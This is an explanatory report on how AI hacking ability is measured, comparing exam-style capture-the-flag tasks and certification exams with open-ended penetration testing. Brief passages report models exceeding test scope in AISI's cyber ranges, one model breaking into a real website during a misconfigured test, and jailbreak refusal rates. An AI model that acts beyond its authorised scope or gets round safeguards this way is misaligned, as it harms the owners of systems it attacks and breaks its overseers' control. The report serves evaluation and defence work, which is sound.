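# Testing AI hacking ability: certification-style exams and open-ended security work

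## What is being measured, and why

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI system can find weaknesses in computers and use them to break in. AI developers, government institutes and specialist security firms run them on new models. Many of the tests are exam-style tasks, which resemble the practical exam for a security certificate. The examiners set the target and know that a solution exists, there is a time limit, and passing depends on an automatic check or a points total. Much professional security work is open-ended and has none of these features. The tester has to decide what to investigate, and may spend weeks on a system without knowing whether it contains a weakness.

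### What an AI hacking agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs software that runs the commands it writes, returns the output and lets it continue for many steps. Evaluators call this software a scaffold or harness. A model in a scaffold is an agent. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, defines an agentic model as one that can "perceive, reason, plan and act independently to achieve specific goals". The agent also has tools (the programs it may run) and a budget of hours, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

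OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes one such setup. OpenAI's experts had the model look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The scaffold was Codex, the company's software for coding agents. The tools included debuggers, disassemblers (programs that turn compiled software back into readable instructions) and web access, and the agent could delegate parts of the job to up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, on a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

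A score from such a test reflects the model together with its prompts, tools, budget and scaffold. With fewer hours or a clumsier scaffold, the same model might have failed. Elicitation is the effort testers put into using these to get a model to show its full ability. Because no one can be sure of having done enough of it, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar caution about a test it published in December 2026. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results. Success is therefore fairly direct evidence of ability, provided the model had not already seen the answer in training, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have done too little elicitation.

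### Four kinds of security test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways of measuring cyber skill, including knowledge quizzes and "uplift" studies, which measure how much AI help improves people's performance. The tests that matter most for this report are those in which the agent itself has to break into something or find out how someone could.

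A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a secret string called the flag. For example, the builders might hide a flag in the private files of a small website with a faulty login page, and pass any agent that submits it.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. For example, a hospital might hire a firm to attack its network for two weeks and then provide a list of faults to repair.

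A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI's range The Last Ones, for instance, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route, a chain of weaknesses that the builders put there for the model to find.

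In some tests, models search real software for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. OpenAI's browser test is one example. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the security testing firm Irregular, extends the search to mobile devices, databases, hosted services and networks with their usual defences in place. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and does not tell the models where to look.

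Most CTF tasks are exam-style, and so are ranges with a planted route, which are longer. Penetration tests and searches for unknown flaws are open-ended. But format alone does not determine which type a task is. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench consists of 22 CTF-style challenges, each with a flag to recover, yet all but one of the flaws behind them are zero-days in real software. An agent cannot look up a published solution to a zero-day challenge, but it knows there is a flag to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

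Ordinary professional penetration tests are the least developed of the four as a way of testing AI. After its work on Mythos Preview, AISI said it would in future track AI-enabled penetration testing on real-world systems.

### Why developers and governments run the tests

Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

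Exam-style scores have fed directly into these decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began to plan as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High as the ability either to develop working zero-day attacks against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Both abilities go well beyond solving CTF puzzles. The scores served as an early warning and a reason to prepare before anyone had shown that a model could do either.

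Governments also test AI hacking ability so they can warn the people who defend networks. In December 2026, after AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the agency wanted organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

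A week earlier, the NCSC had described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Exam-style tasks roughly measure an agent's ability to find and use familiar weaknesses. An agent that can do only this is still a danger to an organisation that has left such weaknesses unrepaired.

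Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a company cannot use an AI's high mark on a CTF about reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) to decide what to spend its security money on. They propose measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, so that defenders can see which stages are about to become cheap. Most headline results in this field are still success rates.

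### Testing with safeguards off

Public AI models have several protections against misuse. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (automatic filters) on inputs and outputs, and looks for abuse afterwards. Evaluators often switch off some or all of these protections. OpenAI (2026) explained in a notice about outside testing that the aim is to measure underlying capability rather than the ordinary behaviour of public models.

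If the safeguards stay on, a low score can mean that the model was unable to do the task or that it declined to try. Refusals can change the score considerably. In a biology test described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI asked 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The model scored 63% on the plain count and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Its true ability lies somewhere between the two, but the first number alone would place it well below the expert benchmark of 80%. Where testers can remove the safeguards, doing so gives a cleaner measurement than adjusting the score for refusals.

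Safeguards can also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up the model's own refusals, but it did not refuse the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also plans for a case with no malicious user, in which the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised, possibly inside the company before any release. In both cases, the damage depends on what the model can do once a protection has failed.

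A result obtained with safeguards off does not show what the public can get from the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described a model that was limited to defensive jobs, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked from creating exploits (working attacks on a flaw). AISI states that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Some published scores come from a setting in between, such as the capability results in *Path to Astra*, which reflect Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive users, and not the default product. Readers can therefore easily overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities when a score is reported without its setting.

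Tests of this kind carry their own risks. In July 2026, AISI was running agents on cyber ranges with cyber classifiers disabled and internet access deliberately switched on, to better match a real attacker's conditions. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate case at Irregular, a set-up mistake connected a CTF-style test to the internet, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

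### A decision that rests on such tests

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows how much can depend on test results. A model meets the threshold if it can find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention ("hardened" means deliberately strengthened against attack). It also meets the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only "a high level desired goal". In the framework's April 2025 text, the zero-day condition applied to "a tool-augmented model", so OpenAI was defining the threshold for something close to an agent rather than a bare model.

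GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, having judged that its strengthened safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

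OpenAI could not have based that decision on exam-style tests alone. It had retired its internal CTF set, one of the tests it had used to assess the High level, because leading models scored so high that their scores no longer distinguished them. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI also gave weight to its expert-led tests, in which specialists supervised the agent but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

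Even so, the rating involved judgement. The definition gives no threshold for how many systems count as "many", or for how strong a defence must be before a system counts as hardened. OpenAI's experts saw the model defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When Irregular tested the same model on FrontierCyber, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, some with zero-days, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

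The conditions in the threshold describe open-ended work, in which an agent has to choose where to look on a system that may have no flaw. Exam-style tasks remove most of that choice and uncertainty, and some evaluators have acknowledged that this limits what the results show. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, partly because the range did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, went further in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), saying that current tests cover perhaps "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". Harder tests have appeared since then.

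Some direct evidence points to a gap between exam-style tasks and open-ended work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the ceiling on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library. The evidence is thin because it concerns a single real flaw, and Booz Allen's report also credits Anthropic's models with spotting that flaw, without explaining how this fits with the zero. The comparison is still the right one to make, since the use of all these scores depends on what an evaluator may conclude about a model's open-ended security work from its success on exam-style tasks.

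## What a timed certification exam measures

Human hackers were taking certification exams long before anyone gave AI models tasks with the same main features. A prominent example is the exam for the OSCP (OffSec Certified Professional), a qualification which the training company OffSec awards to penetration testers. Candidates have about a day to break into a small network and another day to write a report on how they did it.

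OffSec revised the exam in November 2024 and added a second credential, the OSCP+. Anyone who passes now receives both. The OSCP lasts for life, but the OSCP+ expires after three years unless the holder passes another exam or completes further training.

### The OSCP+ exam

OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026) gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines on a private network. That time has to cover meals and sleep, and a proctor monitors the candidates. They then have 24 hours to upload a report.

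Three of the machines are independent and worth 20 points each. Candidates earn 10 points for getting into a machine and 10 for privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary user's access to full control. The other three machines, worth 10, 10 and 20 points, form a small company-style network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. OffSec gives candidates a username and password for this network to start with.

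The pass mark is 70 out of 100. The independent machines are worth 60 points in total and the Active Directory network 40, so nobody can pass on one part alone. For example, a candidate who takes over the whole network can pass by getting into each independent machine, without gaining full control of any. A candidate who gains full control of all the independent machines needs to take over only one machine in the network.

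OffSec places proof files on the machines. Ordinary users can read some of them, but only an administrator can read the others, so the files show how much access a candidate has gained. Candidates enter the contents in an online control panel before time runs out and put a screenshot in the report. The panel does not show whether an entry is correct. A candidate who obtains a file by a method OffSec does not accept gets no points for that machine.

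The report must be detailed enough for a technically competent reader to repeat each attack, and candidates can lose some or all of the points for poor documentation. In its preparation advice, OffSec gives documenting findings 33% of the exam's weight, Active Directory 26%, escalating privileges 18%, identifying vulnerabilities 12% and exploiting systems 11%. It is unclear how these weights fit with a scheme that awards points per machine. One possible explanation is that an attack earns no points without adequate documentation. Identifying vulnerabilities, the area closest to open-ended security work, has a small weight, although candidates also have to look for weaknesses when they escalate privileges or move through the network.

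During the exam, candidates may consult their notes, the course and most of the web. OffSec bans commercial attack tools, mass vulnerability scanners and programs that exploit weaknesses automatically. It says it aims to test skill in "identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities, not in automating the process". Candidates may use the main attack modules of Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made attacks, on only one machine, and they cannot switch to another machine if the attempt fails.

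OffSec forbids candidates to use AI chatbots during the exam or while writing the report. It compares using one to getting help from another person, and says that doing so would share exam information with a third party. It also fears that candidates would rely on the AI instead of applying their own method. Other exam providers have different rules. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* lets candidates use AI for support if they disclose where, why and how, but not to generate their answers.

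No AI agent appears to have made a well-documented attempt at the real OSCP exam. An attempt made without OffSec's cooperation would be hard to publish, because the company's *Academic Policy* treats the exam machines, the attacks that work on them and candidates' reports as confidential. If a vendor describes its agent as "OSCP-level", the comparison is probably based on other machines that the vendor considers similar, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

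### Longer and newer exams

OffSec also runs a more advanced exam, the OSEP (OffSec Experienced Penetration Tester), which lasts 47 hours and 45 minutes, again with 24 hours for the report. Candidates attack a single simulated corporate network. They have to gain a foothold, then reach a critical asset that OffSec has chosen, which they can do by several routes. A candidate passes by reaching that asset or by collecting 100 points along the way. The tool rules are looser than for the OSCP+, and candidates may use open-source programs that find and exploit weaknesses automatically.

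A newer exam, the OSAI (OffSec AI Red Teamer), covers attacks on company systems that include AI. OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who do not will probably find the exam extremely challenging. This contradicts the company's general AI policy, which names the OSEE as the only exam that permits chatbots. The policy page is probably out of date.

| | OSCP+ | OSEP | OSAI |
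|---|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | 23 h 45 min | 47 h 45 min | 24 h |
| Time for the report | 24 h | 24 h | 24 h |
| Target | Six machines, three of them in one network | One corporate network with several routes through it | Ten machines, two of them deliberately not vulnerable |
| Pass mark | 70 of 100 points | The set objective, or 100 points | 75 of 100 points |
| AI chatbots | Forbidden | Forbidden | Encouraged |

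### Why examiners design exams this way

An exam needs targets that candidates can break into, because strong and weak candidates would both score zero on a machine with no usable weakness. When OffSec added Active Directory to the OSCP, three of its student mentors tried the new machines without any information about them, according to *What to Expect From the New OSCP Exam* (M4ud, Ravel and Kourosh, 2022). A trial like this can show whether someone without inside knowledge can find a way in.

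The exam also has a fixed, limited syllabus. OffSec may test anything in the course material, so candidates know what to study. A fixed syllabus makes it easier to write several versions of the exam that are about equally difficult. For the OSEP, OffSec assigns sets of machines at random from a pool, so a candidate who retakes the exam may face a different set.

The disadvantage of a syllabus is that candidates can rehearse it. In Rootinator's *OSCP Plus Certification Review* (2026), a candidate who passed after about six months of study concludes that three online platforms of practice machines were enough, without the official course. This is one person's experience, and OffSec does not publish its pass rate, so it is hard to tell how typical it is. But the review suggests that the exam draws on widely taught techniques.

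The lab has to work, or its faults will affect the score. Each candidate has a dedicated network, and the machines start in their original state. Candidates can reset a machine if they think they have broken it. The OSCP+ allows up to 24 resets, and candidates can have that allowance renewed once. Staff deal with technical problems but give no hints. If the fault is on OffSec's side, the candidate may get more time or a free retake.

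A time limit gives every candidate the same opportunity, with some adjustments. Candidates with a qualifying disability, for example, get three more hours for the OSCP+ and an extra day for the report. But the limit also rewards speed, since someone who would have found the last weakness in the 26th hour gets the same result as someone who would never have found it. The limit affects AI agents differently because they need no sleep and can run in many copies.

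Proof files reduce the examiners' discretion. Two graders may disagree about how skilful an attack was, but they should agree on whether the candidate retrieved the file. Grading the report still takes some judgement, and if a candidate disputes the score, OffSec has a different grader regrade the exam. Until November 2024, candidates could also earn up to 10 bonus points for course exercises. OffSec abolished these for consistency and fairness, so the score now depends only on the exam.

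### Defining the exam-style task

A task is exam-style if it has a set target, a known solution, a time limit, and an automatic or point-based pass mark. Exams usually also have a limited syllabus and a reliable lab, but these are not part of the definition. An exam-style task can require a technique that no course teaches, and open-ended tests also need working equipment.

Most CTF benchmarks fit this definition. For AI agents, a cap on steps, tokens or hours serves as the time limit. Unlike the OSCP, they usually don't require a report, so an agent that finds the flag by luck or by an unintended route gets full credit.

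CTF puzzles can also contain clues from their authors. The organisers of LakeCTF, a competition at the Swiss university EPFL, write "subtle hints" into challenges for human players, and complain in *The no-LLM policy* that AI agents now pick these up too. The owners of a real system have no reason to leave hints for an intruder.

Practice machines, such as those Rootinator used to prepare, have a set target and a known solution but often no time limit. They become exam-style tasks once an evaluator gives an agent a fixed budget and counts its successes. A benchmark described in Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) seems close to this format. Researchers ran 19 models against 300 controlled servers with no knowledge of the particular targets, and the best model succeeded 69.3% of the time. Tech Times calls this a penetration-test success rate but cautions that it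 is not a real-world breach rate.

Some exams are harder to classify. The OSEP lasts two days and lets candidates choose between routes, so it resembles professional work more than a short puzzle does. It is still exam-style, because both the examiners and the candidates know that the routes exist. Length is a poor guide to whether a test is exam-style, since even an hour spent looking for flaws in an unfamiliar program that may have none is open-ended security work.

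An exam that also grades a report is another difficult case, because a person has to judge the writing. OffSec (2026) provides a report template for the OSAI with an executive summary, an outline of the attack, and an account of each machine, much as a report to a client might have. Grading this report makes the exam broader but not open-ended, because the graders already know which weaknesses the machines contain and check the candidate's account against them. In a real penetration test, the report may describe something that nobody else knew about, and someone then has to establish whether it is true.

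The OSAI is a harder case for the definition because two of its machines can't be attacked. A candidate can spend hours on one of them and find nothing, which also happens to professionals. But OffSec states in the exam guide how many of these machines there are, so candidates know that the other eight can be attacked and are worth 100 points in total. The exam as a whole therefore has a known solution, even though those two machines do not. If OffSec withheld the number, and it could be anything up to ten, candidates would lose most of that assurance and the task would be largely open-ended.

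The known solution is the most important of the four features. An open-ended test is still open-ended if evaluators add a time limit and a score. AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, falls outside the definition because it had no planted route, even though AISI chose the target.

### Searching and failing within the exam

The OSCP requires candidates to find the machines' weaknesses themselves rather than follow instructions. They have to examine what each machine is running, form a hypothesis about where it is vulnerable and test it, often without success. In the blog Synthyze, a candidate describes looking for odd files on the Active Directory network and following every possible lead. Candidates also have to divide their time between machines and decide where to use their one chance with Metasploit.

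Candidates also have to do some troubleshooting. When an attack fails, the idea may have been wrong, the candidate may have carried it out incorrectly, or an earlier attempt may have left the machine in a bad state. Resetting the machine helps with the last problem, but candidates have to work out the others alone. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a series of posts from a security firm, advises people to learn from the mistakes in their latest exam attempt before trying again.

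All this is easier than in professional work because the candidate knows there is a way in, so it makes sense to keep looking even after five fruitless hours on an OSCP machine. The OSCP never requires a candidate to conclude that a machine may be secure and that the time would be better spent elsewhere, which a professional tester has to consider after that long on a client's server.

The syllabus further limits what candidates need to look for. The Synthyze author credits patience and a method practised for months, and reports little need for guesswork. Applying a practised method under pressure is a useful skill, and many real systems have familiar weaknesses. But showing that skill is weaker evidence of how someone would handle a system they haven't been taught a method for.

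### From certificate to human competence

OffSec says the OSCP confirms a holder's "ability to conduct comprehensive security assessments". That is a broad claim for a one-day exam that candidates take alone. In another post in its series, SpecterOps lists some ways client work differs from the exam. Most engagements involve at least two consultants, who deal with the client's managers, engineers and security staff. The scope and rules of an engagement also matter in a way that an exam's list of restrictions only partly reproduces.

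An employer can still reasonably treat a pass as good evidence about a human candidate. Someone who passes has usually spent months or years working with computers, and also has much ordinary experience that the exam does not test. Most such people can understand a contract, ask a colleague for help, and see that they shouldn't crash a hospital's server. In people, these abilities tend to accompany technical skill, and an employer can check them through interviews, references and supervision in the first months, so the certificate only has to show technical skill. An AI model lacks this background, so the same score may not be as good evidence of what it can do.

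Passing an exam is no longer enough to qualify even human testers as team leaders under CHECK, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for approving penetration testers. Team leaders used to meet the technical requirement by passing an approved exam. Since 31 March 2025 they have also needed a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, according to *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* by CREST, an industry body that runs some of the exams. CREST says its existing certifications cover most of the technical requirements for the title. Candidates must also pass an assessment of non-technical competences and an overall review.

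Applicants submit evidence of their experience, ethics and professional development, as Pen Test Partners explain in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*. The Cyber Scheme, another exam body, writes that a pass in its exam "merely demonstrates technical competence" and does not replace the other requirements. This is a more defensible account of what a technical exam shows than OffSec's.

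### Accreditation of firms that use AI

In July 2026, CREST began accrediting penetration testing firms for how they use AI. For this accreditation, called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, CREST assesses the organisation, not whether an AI system can pass a hacking exam. Simpson (2026), announcing the scheme for CREST, reported that 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI and 76% had increased their use over the past year. Clients had no recognised way to tell whether a provider was using AI responsibly.

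CREST made two additions to its standards. The first sets requirements for responsible AI use, including governance and transparency, as part of the general requirements for all its accredited providers. The second is an optional annex on penetration testing. CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and discipline process (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Ten companies had gained the new accreditation by 3 September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

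One of the ten was Packetlabs, a Canadian firm whose vice-president of operations summarises the annex in six areas (Kucinic, in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*). Firms must define where AI fits into their method, keep it within the scope the client has authorised, protect the client's data and control any attack content the AI generates. Qualified testers must validate AI-assisted findings, including their severity, and experts must review every report before the client receives it. The annex does not cover fully autonomous attacks by AI.

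None of these areas, as Kucinic describes them, involves measuring how well the AI finds weaknesses. A firm could meet the requirements with a mediocre AI tool if it supervised the tool carefully, but a highly capable agent working alone would not be eligible. CREST has since launched a separate accreditation for firms that test the security of their clients' AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). This accreditation also assesses the firm's people and methods.

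## What open-ended security work involves

In open-ended work, a penetration tester has to suspect something specific, check it, and use the result to decide what to do next. Specialists wrote down a method for this more than fifty years ago, and researchers have since interviewed and observed people doing the work.

### The flaw hypothesis methodology

The System Development Corporation, a US software company, developed the flaw hypothesis methodology while testing its clients' computers. Clark Weissman and Richard Linde described it in papers of 1973 and 1975, and Weissman gave a detailed account for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995). The method is still on the syllabus of *ECS 153A, Computer & Information Security & Privacy I* (2026), a course at the University of California, Davis.

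Weissman defines a flaw as an unspecified capability that someone could exploit. Ordinary testing compares a product with its specification, but flaws have no specification, so testers have to imagine possible flaws and work out how to check for them. Weissman therefore calls penetration testing open-ended, and he doubts that any sensible vendor would bid on "a task without end".

The team begins by studying the system, including its design documents, code and the way people operate it. It then lists possible flaws. In group sessions, members go through each part of the design and suggest how it might fail. Weissman names ten productive sources of ideas, starting with flaws already found in similar systems. Others include unclear designs, the places where two components meet, and assumptions about the system's starting state. He puts plain coding mistakes last because there is no logic to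 where they occur.

The testers write each suspected flaw on its own sheet and rank the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much effort it would take to check. They usually pursue only those ranked high or medium.

Testers check most suspected flaws by reading the code and documents, and spend at most a few days on each. Live tests take a lot of work to prepare, so the team uses them mainly for flaws that are complex or depend on timing. The aim in both cases is to confirm that the flaw exists, and Weissman considers building a full attack a poor use of the team's time.

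When the team confirms a flaw, it tries to generalise by asking whether the flaw is one instance of a wider weakness. In one operating system, testers traced a simple coding error to a piece of code that the developers had reused in many places. Each generalisation suggests new hypotheses, which the team adds to its list. In Weissman's last stage, the team recommends repairs, or other protection where a repair is impractical. The slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) mark this stage "maybe", since testers usually leave repairs to others.

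Much of this work involves investigating suspected flaws that are never confirmed. In Weissman's experience, four people working for six months on a weakly protected system would list about 1,000 possible flaws, assess 400 and confirm 50 to 100, so at least three quarters of the assessments ended without a confirmed flaw. These figures come from an earlier generation of operating systems and may not apply to modern software. Weissman expected far fewer flaws in well-protected systems.

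Weissman also objected to tests that send the team after a hidden target, because hunting for a planted file makes testers spend time perfecting a break-in when they could be looking for more flaws. In the early 1980s, an agency gave testers a week to reach a dummy file on a system it believed was well protected. They had effective control of the operating system within an hour, and the agency stopped the exercise, convinced that it needed a serious assessment of the system's flaws. A CTF flag is the same kind of target. It makes scoring easy, but an agent that has recovered it has no reason to look for anything else.

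### A student team applies the method

Beginners can use the methodology too. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues describe how a graduate class of twelve tested the University of Michigan's main shared computer, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The students knew about operating systems but had no formal experience of breaking into them. They spent the first few weeks learning how the system worked, with lectures from the staff who ran it.

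Early on, the students found a flaw in how some routines checked users' requests, but did not realise how serious it was. They later discovered that it gave an intruder complete control, because nearly all the system's protections depended on one area of memory. They then concentrated on that area and the barriers around it. They could also ignore large parts of the system, such as the code that handles input and output, because an intruder could attack those parts only after taking control.

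Hebbard and colleagues concluded that understanding the system was far more useful than trying to study all its code. The students found flaws at an increasing rate until the course ended, so their results depended on the length of the course as well as the security of the computer.

### The phases in NIST SP 800-115

NIST, the US standards institute, divides a penetration test into four phases in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115). During planning, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals, and no testing takes place. In discovery, the testers gather information about the network and check it against databases of known vulnerabilities and their own knowledge. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they found. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends with a final report.

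The guide includes a loop from attack back to discovery. A successful attack often gives testers only partial access, or just teaches them something about the network. They use that access or knowledge to look for further weaknesses, much as Weissman's teams drew new hypotheses from a confirmed flaw.

NIST's testers confirm a weakness by exploiting it, while Weissman's mostly do so by reading, partly because they test different things. A team with an operating system's source code can often check a suspected weakness from the code alone, but a team outside a company's network may have to try exploiting it to find out. NIST also relies more on known vulnerabilities, although it notes that manual work can uncover new or obscure ones that automatic scanners miss.

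NIST advises testers to try another vulnerability if an attack on one "proves impossible". Its account of the attack phase does not explain how testers can tell an impossible attack from one they carried out badly.

Professionals do not always follow such guides. Happe and Cito (2025) report in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that testers often organise real engagements around "Top 10" lists of common weaknesses. Much paid work therefore relies on familiar problems, as a certification exam does. But the entries are broad. For "Security Misconfiguration", for example, the tester still has to decide which settings to suspect on a particular system.

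### Studies of specialists at work

In 2018, Daniel Votipka and colleagues published interviews with 25 people who look for security flaws. Some were testers, who examine software before its release, and others were hackers, who examine it afterwards, often for a reward. Both groups followed much the same process, from gathering information and understanding the program to recognising a vulnerability and reporting it. The researchers attributed the groups' different results largely to differences in experience and in the security knowledge that came from it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes adding one step to this process, in which the team deliberately chooses which software to examine.

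In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied one part of this work more closely by interviewing and observing 16 reverse engineers. The engineers first got an overview of the program, then scanned its components for anything relevant, and finally ran focused experiments. They mostly read code in the first two phases and ran the program only in the last. Weissman recommends a similar order, with study and desk checks before live tests.

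Understanding an unfamiliar program can take hours. For *RE-Mind*, researchers recorded 39 novices and 33 experts analysing two programs they had not seen before. They spent 16,325 minutes in total, an average of almost four hours per person. In a test with a short time limit, a person might run out of time before knowing enough to suspect anything specific.

Keeping track of ideas is also hard, even for experienced people. The reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) struggled to manage their hypotheses, organise results and report their findings. Weissman's sheets are one remedy. The Michigan students instead kept a written report of every suspected flaw, including those they never confirmed, to record which areas they had already checked.

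The interview and observation studies agree with the older guides on the general order of the work. They are weaker evidence about why one tester succeeds where another fails, because they are small and describe what specialists do without measuring which habits uncover the most flaws.

### Four activities behind one score

A pass-or-fail score combines several activities that require different abilities. Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its website for booking appointments.

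The tester first has to form a hypothesis specific enough to check. For example, the site might verify that a visitor has logged in, but not that the appointment on the screen belongs to that visitor. Coming up with this hypothesis takes knowledge of how such sites tend to fail and some understanding of this particular site.

The tester then designs a test that could refute the hypothesis. The hospital could set up accounts for two invented patients, and the tester could check whether one can see the other's appointment. Finding more signs of careless programming would be a poor substitute, because a carelessly built site may still restrict access to appointments correctly.

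If the site responds with an error page, the tester has to work out why. The site may have correctly refused the request, in which case the hypothesis is probably wrong. But the test account may have expired, the tester's software may have garbled the request, or the site may have been down. As a simple control, the tester can check whether the first patient can still open their own appointment. If not, the problem lies in the test, and the error page is not evidence about the suspected weakness.

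Finally, the tester must decide when to stop, weighing the chance that another attempt will succeed against what else they could do for the hospital in the same time. A tester who is good at the other three activities can still do this one badly, for example by spending a whole engagement on a clever idea that was never likely to work.

### How far a failed test should lower belief

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A test misses a real flaw 40% of the time and never gives a false alarm. A tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a certain flaw, then runs the test and finds nothing.

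Suppose a tester thinks each of 100 systems has a 30% chance of having the flaw, and 30 of them do. The test misses the flaw in 12 of those 30, and it also finds nothing in the 70 systems without the flaw. It therefore finds nothing in 82 systems, 12 of which have the flaw. When the test finds nothing, the tester's belief that a system has the flaw should fall from 30% to 12 out of 82, or about 15%.

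Suppose the tester had instead started out 80% sure the flaw was there. Of 100 such systems, the test finds nothing in 32 of the 80 that have the flaw and in all 20 that don't. After finding nothing, the tester should therefore be 32 out of 52, or about 62%, sure, so the flaw is still more likely than not. Running the test again would have a 37% chance of finding it, compared with 9% for the tester who started at 30%.

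| Belief before testing | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 62% | 39% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that each run has an independent 40% chance of missing the flaw. If a broken tool caused the first failure, it will also cause the second and third, so repeating the test adds almost nothing. A tester should therefore diagnose a failure before deciding to give up.

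The bottom row applies to an exam machine as a whole, because the candidate knows there is a way in, but it doesn't apply to any single idea about where that is. Suppose the machine has exactly one flaw, equally likely to be in any of four places, and a candidate tests each place once without success. The candidate still knows that one of them contains the flaw, and should test them all again, since a test can miss a flaw. Now suppose a professional examines the same four places in a client's system, but starts with only a 50% chance that there is a flaw at all. After the same four failures, that chance falls to 29%, and after a second round it falls to 14%. The professional may well be right to move on, so an exam can reward persistence that would waste a client's money.

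Real testers rarely have such figures, and their starting beliefs can be badly wrong. Weissman recalls that people expected flaws in one IBM operating system to be hard to find. Another team then reported more than twenty after less than ten hours of work, and said that only a lack of time kept the number from being higher.

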